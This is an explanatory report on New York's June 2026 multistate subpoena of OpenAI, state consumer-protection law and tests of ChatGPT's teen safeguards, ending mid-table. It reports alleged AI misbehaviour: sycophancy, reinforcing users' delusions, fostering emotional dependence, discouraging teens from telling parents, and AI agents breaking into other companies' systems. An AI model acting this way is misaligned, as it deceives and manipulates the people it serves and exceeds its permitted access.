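# The June 2026 multistate investigation of OpenAI and state enforcement against AI companies

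## How state attorneys general use consumer-protection law

Every US state has an attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, and no federal agency directs the office's work. When attorneys general object to how a company treats the public, they usually act under state consumer-protection laws, which prohibit deceptive and, in most states, unfair business practices. Lawyers often call these UDAP laws, short for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices". New York's attorney general, Letitia James, used this body of law in June 2026 to subpoena OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on behalf of a coalition of states. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and issuing one during an investigation does not accuse the company of breaking the law.

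An attorney general needs no AI statute to act against an AI company, because consumer-protection statutes cover commerce in general. New York's main one is section 349 of the General Business Law. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*, covers "any business, trade or commerce" and any service that a company provides in the state, whether or not another law also applies. A chatbot subscription is such a service. The statute also covers companies based elsewhere that do business in New York, which matters because most large AI developers are in California.

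State officials were making this argument well before 2026. California's attorney general issued legal advisories in January 2025 on how the state's law applies to AI, and in July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over its use of AI and other consumer-protection violations, according to the lawyers Weaver, Cease and Kromm (2026) in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*. A state that passes an AI statute may enforce it through the older law. A Colorado act, for example, makes each violation a deceptive trade practice and lets only the attorney general enforce it, according to *Member Alert Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law* from RMAI, a trade association for the debt-collection industry.

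### What counts as deceptive or unfair

Section 349 bans deceptive acts without defining them. New York's highest court set out the test in *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995). The conduct must be "consumer-oriented", meaning that it affects consumers at large and not only the two sides of a private contract dispute. It must also be materially misleading to a reasonable consumer acting reasonably. Intent to deceive is not required. A private plaintiff must prove an injury, but the attorney general can act before consumers are harmed, a point that *What We Learned from … New York*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, attributes to an official.

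Unfairness is a different claim, and it can succeed where every statement the company made was true. The current New York definition, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8811* (2026), has three parts:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury;
- people cannot reasonably avoid that injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

"Likely to cause" means that a state need not show that harm has already occurred, and the definition does not depend on what the company intended. The claim is still not easy to prove. If a state objected to a chatbot design that keeps distressed users talking late into the night, it would have to show that the injury is substantial, that users could not reasonably have avoided it by closing the app, and that the design's benefits to other users do not outweigh the harm. The company could contest each point with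 its own data, which is one reason an attorney general would want to see that data before bringing a claim.

New York also bans "abusive" practices, a concept the legislature took from federal consumer-finance law. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests. The reliance clause could matter for products that people use as advisers.

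Section 349 covered only deception until New York's FAIR Business Practices Act added unfair and abusive practices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and it took effect on 17 February 2026. WilmerHale's *Governor Hochul Signs the New York FAIR Business Practices Act Into Law* (2026) calls it the first update to the state's consumer-protection law in 45 years. As passed, the act would have let the attorney general sue over conduct that was not consumer-oriented. A follow-up act of 27 March 2026 removed that provision, as Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026) explains. The follow-up act also confirmed that private plaintiffs can sue only over deception, which leaves unfairness and abusiveness claims to the attorney general.

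The unfairness power had been in effect for less than four months when James served the OpenAI subpoena. Courts generally presume that a statute creating new liability applies only to later conduct, so claims over anything a company did before mid-February 2026 probably have to be brought under the older law.

New York's older law is still broad because the attorney general can also use Section 63(12) of the Executive Law. The provision, in the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025), lets the attorney general go to court over "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business. Fraud includes any deception, misrepresentation, concealment or false promise. New York courts ask only whether the conduct has the capacity or tendency to deceive, and do not require proof of intent or that anyone relied on the statement. The statute's definition of "repeated" includes any conduct that affects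 more than one person, so the requirement is easy to meet for a product with millions of users.

Colorado's statute, published by Public.Law as *C.R.S. Section 6-1-105*, lists many specific deceptive trade practices, including some that involve flood-damaged goods and radon tests. The one most likely to apply to an AI company is making a false representation about the characteristics, uses or benefits of a service. The statute also has a catch-all that covers any "unfair, unconscionable, deceptive, deliberately misleading, false, or fraudulent act or practice".

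The catch-all dates from 2019. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), that year's bill also removed the requirements that the state prove the practice had a significant public impact and that the company acted knowingly. Proof of recklessness is now enough. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Department of Law Legislative Report* (2026), an act that the governor signed on 2 June 2026 consolidates overlapping violations in the statute. The lettering of the items may therefore change.

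Colorado, unlike New York, still requires proof of the company's state of mind under the false-representation provision and the catch-all. It defines "recklessly" as a reckless disregard for the truth or falsity of a statement or advertisement. That definition fits an exaggerated accuracy claim much better than a design choice, because a feature that encourages long conversations is neither true nor false. A company defending such a feature in Colorado would probably make that argument.

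### The course of an investigation

An investigation usually opens quietly, after consumer complaints, press reports or a tip from another state. No judge has to approve it. Colorado's attorney general needs "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has engaged in a deceptive trade practice (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 6-1-108*). New York's statutes allow subpoenas in connection with a proposed court action and set no comparable threshold. An article in The Daily Record (2019), a New York legal newspaper, reports that the attorney general's office can demand documents and sworn testimony on short notice without starting a court case, and that the target has minimal protections.

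The next step is a subpoena, which can cover more than files. According to Counsel Stack's *Powers of attorney general and district attorneys*, Colorado's attorney general may also request a written statement under oath and question any person under oath about sales and advertising. Rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2021) explained in a statement of basis and purpose also let the office make a company name people who know the subject and whose testimony binds the company. A company with its records in another state must either bring them to Colorado or pay for officials to travel to read them.

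Then the lawyers negotiate. A first demand tends to be broad, and the company's counsel will try to shorten the period it covers, limit whose email the company has to search, and agree on which documents to hand over first. They will also want the state to promise confidentiality for trade secrets, which for an AI company might include training methods and internal test results. The company then hands over documents in batches, often over many months, and the state may send further demands as it reads them.

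If the talks fail, either side can go to court. Under New York's civil practice rules, a company first asks the attorney general to withdraw or narrow the subpoena, and can then ask a state court to quash or modify it. If the company does not comply, the attorney general can ask the court to compel it. Most companies prefer to bargain because they seldom win outright at this stage. The state mainly has to show that the material it requests is reasonably related to a legitimate inquiry.

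An investigation can end without any action, and the attorney general's office may never announce that it has closed the file. It can also end in a settlement. In New York, a settlement often takes the form of an "assurance of discontinuance," in which the company promises to stop a practice and the attorney general accepts that promise instead of suing. If the company breaks the promise, evidence of the breach counts in a later case as prima facie proof that the company broke the underlying law, leaving the company to rebut it.

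The state can also sue. Under section 349, the attorney general must normally first give the company ten calendar days to explain in writing why it should not be sued, up from five business days before the March 2026 amendment. Section 63(12) allows a faster "special proceeding" on five days' notice. Kelley Drye likens this to summary judgment, in which a judge decides on the written evidence without a full trial.

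An investigation can take years even when the procedure at the end is fast. According to the appeals court's decision in *People v TEI* (2016), about the business once known as Trump University, the attorney general began looking at for-profit schools in early 2011 and sent the subpoena that May. The lawsuit came in August 2013, 27 months after the subpoena.

### How states work together

In a multistate investigation, several attorneys general share the work of one inquiry. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023* covers a panel of attorneys general and senior staff who described a multistate as two or more states that volunteer to act together. The groups range from a few states to almost all of them, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Multistate actions are routine, averaging 25 to 35 settlements a year according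 to NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*.

A large group usually has an executive committee, a handful of states whose staff draft the demands, read the documents and negotiate with the company. The other states contribute what they can and wait for a proposal. This saves money for the states and for the company, which can deal with one set of lawyers instead of dozens, but it also concentrates power in the committee. Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* recounts complaints from attorneys general on a conference panel that executive committees sometimes divide settlement money in ways that are unfair to other members.

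A state can leave a multistate investigation because the group has no legal powers of its own. Each state's claim arises under its own statute and belongs to its own people, so an executive committee cannot settle for a state that does not sign. A state that finds the terms too weak can stay out and sue alone, and one that does not want to wait can sue before the others are ready. After jointly investigating Meta, for instance, some states sued as a group and others sued alone in their own courts. Differences between the statutes give states another reason to separate. An internal email showing that managers doubted an advertising claim would be useful to New York, but it might determine whether Colorado has a case at all.

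Attorneys general can win large settlements when they stay united. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach that had exposed the data of nearly 150 million people. A coalition of attorneys general investigated and found that the company had known of a critical software flaw and failed to fix it. Fifty attorneys general signed the settlement, which, according to NAAG, included $425 million for consumers, $175 million for the states, and changes to the company's practices nationwide.

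### Remedies, and how penalties add up

A court can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop a practice. For a technology company, this may be the most important remedy, because it can determine how a product works or what the company must disclose about it. A court can also order restitution, which returns money to the people who lost it. In New York, a judge may also appoint a monitor or receiver, freeze assets while the case is pending, or make the company give up its profits.

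Civil penalties are separate and go to the state. The New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023) sets a maximum of $5,000 per violation, with a higher tier for conduct during a market emergency. It doesn't define what counts as one violation, though the total penalty largely depends on that.

A hypothetical company advertises its chatbot's health answers as "checked by doctors" when no doctor has seen them. Over 30 days, 200,000 New Yorkers see the advertisement, and 20,000 of them pay $20 for a month's subscription.

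| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each day it ran | 30 | $150,000 |
| Each subscriber | 20,000 | $100 million |
| Each person who saw it | 200,000 | $1 billion |

The facts are the same in every row. Restitution, by comparison, would total $400,000 if every subscriber got a full refund. The figures in the table are maximums, and a judge can award far less, so the bottom row is not a forecast. But the company's lawyers cannot be sure which count a court would accept, and that uncertainty gives the state leverage in settlement talks long before a judge rules.

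Section 349 gives a company one complete defence, which applies if its conduct is subject to, and complies with, the rules of the Federal Trade Commission or another federal agency.

### An early AI case: Pieces Technologies

Texas applied this kind of law to generative AI in 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that drafted summaries of patients' care inside hospitals' electronic health records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had recently said its software had drafted more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

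Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact, and in a patient's record it could affect treatment. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, considered the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the company's claims may have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The act allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, twice New York's maximum, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

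Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024 (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). It was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", the Texas counterpart of New York's assurance of discontinuance. Pieces agreed either to clearly define in its advertising the metrics it used (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*) or to have an outside auditor substantiate the claims.

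A duty to define the metric matters because the advertised rate meant little without a definition. If it was the share of summaries with a severe error, it implied fewer than 54 such summaries among 5.4 million. The same rate would allow many more if it was the share of individual statements with a severe error and each summary contained dozens of statements.

Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement was to last five years, though the company said Texas could rescind it after one. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

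## The June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the subpoena on OpenAI on Friday 12 June 2026 without announcing it. The Wall Street Journal first reported it that evening, citing people familiar with the matter. The newspaper had also seen the subpoena, according to excerpts from its article in Slashdot's *OpenAI Investigated By Coalition of America's State Attorneys General*. The Journal disclosed that its parent company has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI.

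At 7:32 p.m., Reuters said it could not verify the Wall Street Journal's report (Méndez, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports*). By 9:03 p.m., it was citing its own source and reported that New York had sent the subpoena (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*). OpenAI confirmed the investigation the same night and said it took the states' concerns seriously, but its spokesperson would not name the states or describe what they had requested (Miami Herald, 2026, *OpenAI probed by coalition of state attorneys general*).

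On Saturday, OpenAI said that the attorneys general wanted internal documents on user data, the safety of minors and advertising, among other practices, according to a New York Times report cited in the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The Associated Press emailed a dozen of the attorneys general that day to ask for details, but none had replied when it published Condon (2026), *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. On Monday 15 June, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the state offices, as Miller (2026) reported in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*.

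The states' silence is normal at this stage, because an office that discusses an open inquiry gives the company grounds to complain of unfair treatment. With the states silent, almost everything known about the subpoena comes from anonymous sources or OpenAI. The subpoena is not public, so nobody outside the investigation can check which years it covers, when the documents are due or which statutes New York cited.

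### What New York asked for

*OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, which is the fullest. The nine subjects are advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer data, health data, minors, seniors, deep learning models, model sycophancy and company policies. OpenAI has confirmed only advertising, user data and minors. Reuters' source named every subject except sycophancy, so the Journal is the only source for that one. It is probably right, because the newspaper had seen the subpoena.

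The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reports that New York asked about policies on safety testing before product releases. That would be a natural request, but the article gives no source for it, and OpenAI had declined to describe the subpoena in detail.

None of the press reports explain which legal claim each subject might support. The claims suggested below are inferences from the consumer-protection law that New York and Colorado enforce.

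Advertising could mean the way OpenAI promotes ChatGPT or the advertisements it shows to users. If OpenAI has promoted ChatGPT as safe for families or dependable on medical questions, a state would ask whether that would mislead a reasonable consumer, and would compare the claim with the company's own test results. Texas did much the same with the hallucination rate that Pieces Technologies advertised. For advertisements shown to users, a state would ask whether people can tell a paid placement from an ordinary answer, and whether what they type in a private conversation determines which advertisements they see. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had "disallowed advertising that targets kids", and a state can check that claim against the company's records.

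Engagement and retention fit an unfairness claim better than a deception claim. Internal records could show which measures of use the product teams were trying to raise and whether anyone noticed that a change kept distressed users talking longer. A state would need those records because published averages can hide heavy use. OpenAI said in October that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If 2% of teenage users spent five hours a day on it, they would add only six minutes to that average. "Retention" may also refer to more ordinary matters, such as how hard it is to cancel a subscription.

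The consumer-data request probably has the most conventional purpose. Investigators can compare a company's privacy promises with its practices: how long it keeps conversations, who can read them, whether it uses them to train models, and whether the delete button works. New York does not have to prove intent, so a deletion tool that failed because of a software bug could support a claim if the company had told users it worked.

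Health data is another problem, because people tell chatbots about their symptoms, medication and moods. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but it generally does not cover an app that a person uses alone at home. Users may assume that these conversations have the same protection as a visit to a doctor. A state could ask whether OpenAI encouraged that assumption or did anything to correct it. OpenAI had faced criticism over its use of health data before the subpoena, according to Condon.

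OpenAI's rules set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. A state would want to know how many children under 13 use ChatGPT, how often the company's age-prediction system is wrong, and whether its statements to parents about parental controls were accurate. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which state attorneys general can enforce, requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects data on children under 13. An unfairness claim is also easier to make for a child than for an adult, since a court is less likely to expect a 13-year-old to recognise a risk and avoid it. OpenAI could reply that parents could have avoided the risk by using the controls, which is presumably one reason to ask how many parents use them.

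Seniors are a more surprising inclusion on the list than children, who have had far more press attention. New York's new ban on abusive practices may explain their inclusion, since it protects people who cannot look after their own interests. Section 349-c of the General Business Law also allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for deception aimed at people aged 65 or over, on top of the usual maximum of $5,000. To claim the extra penalty, the state would need to know how old the affected users were, and OpenAI may be the only party with that information.

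"Deep learning models" is an odd phrase in a consumer-protection subpoena. Deep learning is the technique behind ChatGPT, in which a many-layered network learns patterns from very large numbers of examples. Investigators may need to establish which model was in use on a given date, because OpenAI regularly replaces the model without changing the product's name. They may also want the results of tests that OpenAI ran before each release. Those results would matter most in Colorado, where the state has to prove that a company acted knowingly or recklessly. A test report that described a fault before launch would be strong evidence of that.

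Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they want, is the subject most specific to AI. A person who asks ChatGPT whether to stop taking a medicine is relying on it for an accurate answer. If OpenAI knew that its training methods rewarded agreement over accuracy, New York could argue that the company took unreasonable advantage of that reliance. It could also argue that OpenAI deceived users by marketing ChatGPT as a source of advice when it tended to flatter them. Both arguments are new. A court might not treat a flattering reply to one user as a representation by OpenAI about its product, and it might want evidence of what the company itself told the public.

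Company policies could be relevant to all of the other subjects. Internal rules show what employees should do when, for example, a user describes a plan to hurt someone. A gap between those rules and the company's public commitments could amount to deception. The rules also show who approved a decision.

The list does not include self-harm or violence as separate items, although they dominated the news coverage. Either could fall under minors, sycophancy or company policies. The list is also a journalist's summary of what may be dozens of numbered requests.

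### Which states are taking part

Most people have seen the number of states given as 42, which is probably a mistake. *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*, a story by the Turkish news agency Anadolu that TRT World published, gave that figure and credited the Journal. The Next Web also used it, as did Harvey (2026) in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

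In the excerpts on Slashdot, however, the Journal gives no number for the coalition. It uses the figure 42 later, for the attorneys general who sent an earlier letter to OpenAI and other AI companies in December 2025. Anadolu's story attributes that letter to "the 42 state attorneys general", as if the two groups were the same. A writer working quickly from the Journal's article could easily have confused them.

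The number could still be right. A coalition of that size would not be unusual, since fifty attorneys general signed the Equifax settlement, and many of those who signed the December letter may well have joined the investigation. But none of the news organisations that did their own reporting has supported the figure. Reuters wrote of "a coalition" and the Associated Press of "several states". The Next Web's article is weak evidence for the figure because it also states that OpenAI declined to identify the states involved, and it dates the Journal's report to Thursday, the day before New York served the subpoena.

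New York is certainly part of the investigation, and Colorado's involvement is well supported. According to the ABA Journal, the New York Times named both among the states leading it. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* instead names New York and California as the leaders, without giving a source. OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco are a reason to expect California's involvement, but not evidence of it. As of early December 2026, there is no official list of members, and no attorney general has publicly confirmed how many states are involved.

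The number of subpoenas is also unclear. The Daily Tribune's *Growing backlash puts OpenAI in regulators crosshairs* (2026) reports that attorneys general issued "subpoenas", while the Associated Press wrote of one subpoena "from several states". The only one anybody has described came from New York. One may be enough, because companies in multistate investigations often let the state that receives the documents share them with the others under a confidentiality agreement. If OpenAI refused to allow this, Colorado and the other states would have to send demands under their own statutes.

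The number of states in the group affects what OpenAI can gain by settling. If it settled with five states, the other 45 could still sue over the same conduct, while an agreement with nearly all of them would come close to ending the matter. The number also affects how strong a sign of tougher oversight the investigation is. Harvey calls it the broadest investigation that any state government has opened into an AI company. The range of subjects partly supports that description however many states are involved, but the headline relies on an unconfirmed count.

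### The public offering and the duty to disclose

On Monday 8 June, four days before New York served the subpoena, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO). A source told Reuters to expect the IPO in September at the earliest, at a valuation that might reach $1 trillion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, when it raised $122 billion.

There is no evidence that the states chose the date because of the filing. A coalition usually needs weeks to agree on a draft subpoena, so the work probably began before OpenAI's announcement. None of the subpoena's reported subjects concerns the offering. The timing was still awkward for OpenAI, which would soon have to describe its legal risks to investors.

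A month earlier, on 12 May, another group of attorneys general, Montana's Austin Knudsen and nine others, had written about the offering to Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that reviews share offerings. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) describes their concern about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who reportedly held personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. The attorneys general argued that state pension funds would likely become "forced buyers" of the shares, because many invest through pooled funds that would have to include a company of OpenAI's size. They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely and make sure that conflicts of interest and executives' transactions were publicly disclosed.

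The ten attorneys general wrote their letter on behalf of people whose pensions might end up in OpenAI shares, and they had no power to make the SEC act. The June coalition is investigating how OpenAI treats its users, and it can go to court if the company does not answer the subpoena. It is not known whether any state belongs to both groups.

The SEC's rule on legal proceedings may not require OpenAI to disclose the investigation in its S-1, the registration document that contains the prospectus, although The Next Web states that OpenAI will have to. The rule, Item 103 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to describe material legal proceedings that are pending and any that it knows a government authority is contemplating, and a subpoena may be neither. In *In re Lions Gate Entertainment* (2016), a federal court in New York held that an SEC investigation was not by itself a pending legal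 proceeding under Item 103.

OpenAI's lawyers would still almost certainly advise it to mention the subpoena in its registration statement. Item 105 requires a company to disclose the material factors that make its shares risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A warning that regulators "may" investigate would mislead investors if regulators had already started. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy the shares can sue over a material omission that makes the registration statement misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

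Investors might not learn much from the disclosure. Companies tend to cover an open investigation in one paragraph, where they give the general subject, say they are cooperating and warn that they cannot predict the outcome. They seldom list the states, so a prospectus might not identify the 42.

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. When a company files confidentially, SEC staff review the draft in private, and the company does not have to publish it until 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. In September, OpenAI ruled out an offering in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman told Fortune the company would not rush. The EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*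 (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new expectation.

OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Nothing in the reporting connects the lower interest to the states' investigation. Securities-fraud law also covers private sales, so investors in this round may know more about the subpoena than the public does.

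### The "growing backlash"

The New York Times described the investigation as part of a "growing backlash over AI", a phrase also used in GigaLaw's *States Investigating OpenAI for Privacy Practices, Minor Safety*. According to the ABA Journal, the Times cited as evidence that states had been scrutinising AI more closely and had introduced dozens of bills to regulate it. The Daily Tribune lists other public concerns: reports of children who harmed themselves after talking to chatbots, AI scams, job losses, and privacy. Florida had sued OpenAI at the start of the month.

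Private lawsuits against OpenAI were also increasing. The day before New York served the subpoena, a Canadian mother sued the company and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself. The Next Web reported dozens of individual suits against the company. They include one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and claims by seven families over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

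The ABA Journal's figure of over 100 state laws prohibiting children and young adults from using chatbots should be ignored. It would mean an average of more than two bans per state, some of them covering adults, yet OpenAI still offers ChatGPT to users aged 13 and over. The number probably comes from a broader count of state laws on AI.

"Backlash" is a loose word for all this, and the Journal's more modest description, "the latest in a series of legal actions by states", is easier to support. States can use consumer-protection statutes to act on misleading statements to parents or careless handling of health data, both of which are close to subjects on New York's list, but the statutes let them do almost nothing about lost jobs. Public anger may have made the investigation more attractive to elected officials, though state lawyers had been preparing the legal basis for it since at least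 January 2025, when California issued its advisories on AI.

### The position in December 2026

Nearly six months after New York served the subpoena, the coalition has not announced findings, a settlement, a lawsuit of its own or the end of the inquiry, and no other state has publicly joined. Neither side has publicly gone to court over the subpoena, which suggests that OpenAI is producing documents or still negotiating about which ones to produce. This is early for such an investigation. In the Trump University case, New York sued 27 months after its subpoena.

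Eight other states have already sued OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each filed suit in their own state courts under their own consumer-protection laws, according to *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026). New York, Colorado and California were not among them. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, also led the letter to the SEC.

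Many of the allegations match subjects on New York's list. The states say that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and reinforces users' delusions, that OpenAI designed it to encourage emotional dependence, and that the company misled parents about the risks. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

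The reports do not connect the suits to the June investigation, though the overlap might suggest a link. The eight states could have been members of the investigation that decided not to wait, or they could have built their cases independently from public reports and private lawsuits. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, because four months is a short time to demand, receive and read a large company's internal documents. Part of the case cannot have come from the June list, because the states also complain about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and the best-known of those intrusions came to light only in July.

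The eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas has also asked for limits on testing advanced AI and developing self-improving models until further safeguards are in place. Courts regularly use consumer-protection law to change how a company sells or designs a product. An order restricting a company's research would go much further, and Arkansas would have to explain how unreleased models harm consumers in the state.

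OpenAI responded to the suits by citing its protections for children and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It may also argue that the complaints are out of date. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. This argument would not defeat a claim for penalties over earlier conduct, but it could weaken the case for a court order. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in October that some of its protections do not work as intended.

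Matthew Bergman, the founding attorney of the Social Media Victims Law Center, called the suits "the most significant coordinated state action ever taken against an artificial intelligence company". His centre represents people who sue technology companies, so he is not neutral. But the October suits are a firmer sign of escalation than the June subpoena in at least one respect, because eight states have made public accusations that they will now have to prove.

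Alabama also issued its own subpoena to OpenAI over the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced this separate investigation on 24 August.

New York does not have to hurry, because the attorney general has six years to bring a case under Section 63(12). She can sue over conduct from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 until late 2028. While the coalition continues its work, James can also learn from the October cases, in which judges in eight states may soon have to decide whether laws written for ordinary commerce apply to what a chatbot tells its users.

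## OpenAI's public response

An OpenAI spokesperson gave news organisations a short statement on 12 June, and the company emailed one to the Associated Press the next day. OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns "seriously" and intended to "engage constructively with their offices". According to the Miami Herald, it was already cooperating. The company also said that ChatGPT now had "a more protective experience for minors and people experiencing difficult situations" and directed them to real-world help. Condon also reported that OpenAI cited age prediction, tools for parents and a ban on advertising that targets children.

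OpenAI gave no details of the request and had still not confirmed the other states involved when Euronews (2026) covered the investigation on 15 June. In the published parts of its statement, the company did not deny breaking the law. It was more combative a year earlier, when critics petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". The difference may mean little, because a subpoena is not an accusation.

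OpenAI does not appear to have commented further on this investigation since June. Its later replies to state officials concerned other matters, such as the October lawsuits. But it has described all the safeguards on its website, and outsiders have tested several of them.

### The safeguards OpenAI cited

All of the safeguards were in place before the subpoena. The oldest are the parental controls, which OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced on 29 September 2025. Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts. Once the accounts are linked, the parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off features such as voice and memory, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent.

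OpenAI also alerts parents if a teenager whose account is linked to theirs seems to be in danger. Software flags a conversation that suggests self-harm, a small team reviews it, and OpenAI contacts the parent if the team sees signs of acute distress. The company warned that its guardrails were "not foolproof". It also said that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped inform its approach.

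The alerts performed poorly in tests reported in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The group began testing on 13 July, so its early results are the closest available measure of the product OpenAI described in June. Testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had judged that 541 of the prompts called for crisis resources. The parent's account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message.

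Later, the testers set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but received no alerts. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI told the group that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts were newer than that. But OpenAI added this requirement to its help article only after reviewing the group's draft, so parents who had just linked an account could easily have believed the alerts were working.

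In August, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many families use linked accounts or how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began introducing age prediction, which is meant to catch teenagers who give a false age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, and the age they gave. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults whom the model misjudges can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, they can also use a government ID.

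The system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. At that rate, 120,000 of every million minors it assessed would get the adult version. OpenAI could lower the rate by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors. Some adults were already stuck in the teenage version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

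Common Sense Media also tried to trigger the system from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but none of the accounts was moved to the teenage version. A week may be too short for a model that relies on patterns over time. Even so, OpenAI had told the public that it would "default to a safer experience" when it was unsure of someone's age. An attorney general could ask whether it did so for users who said they were 13.

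ChatGPT may suggest that users in distress contact a crisis helpline, emergency services or someone they trust. On 7 May, five weeks before the subpoena, OpenAI also launched a feature that lets adults name a "trusted contact", who must accept an invitation. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained reviewers decide whether to do so. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets a target of under an hour for that review. Any message to the contact gives the general reason for concern but does not quote the conversation. The feature does not help people who never set it up, who may include many of the most isolated users.

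Common Sense Media measured how often ChatGPT directed teenagers to sources of help. Its testers ran the same 201 prompts before and after 18 August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections and study tools. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that each prompt called for a crisis resource.

| What ChatGPT's response included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
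| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
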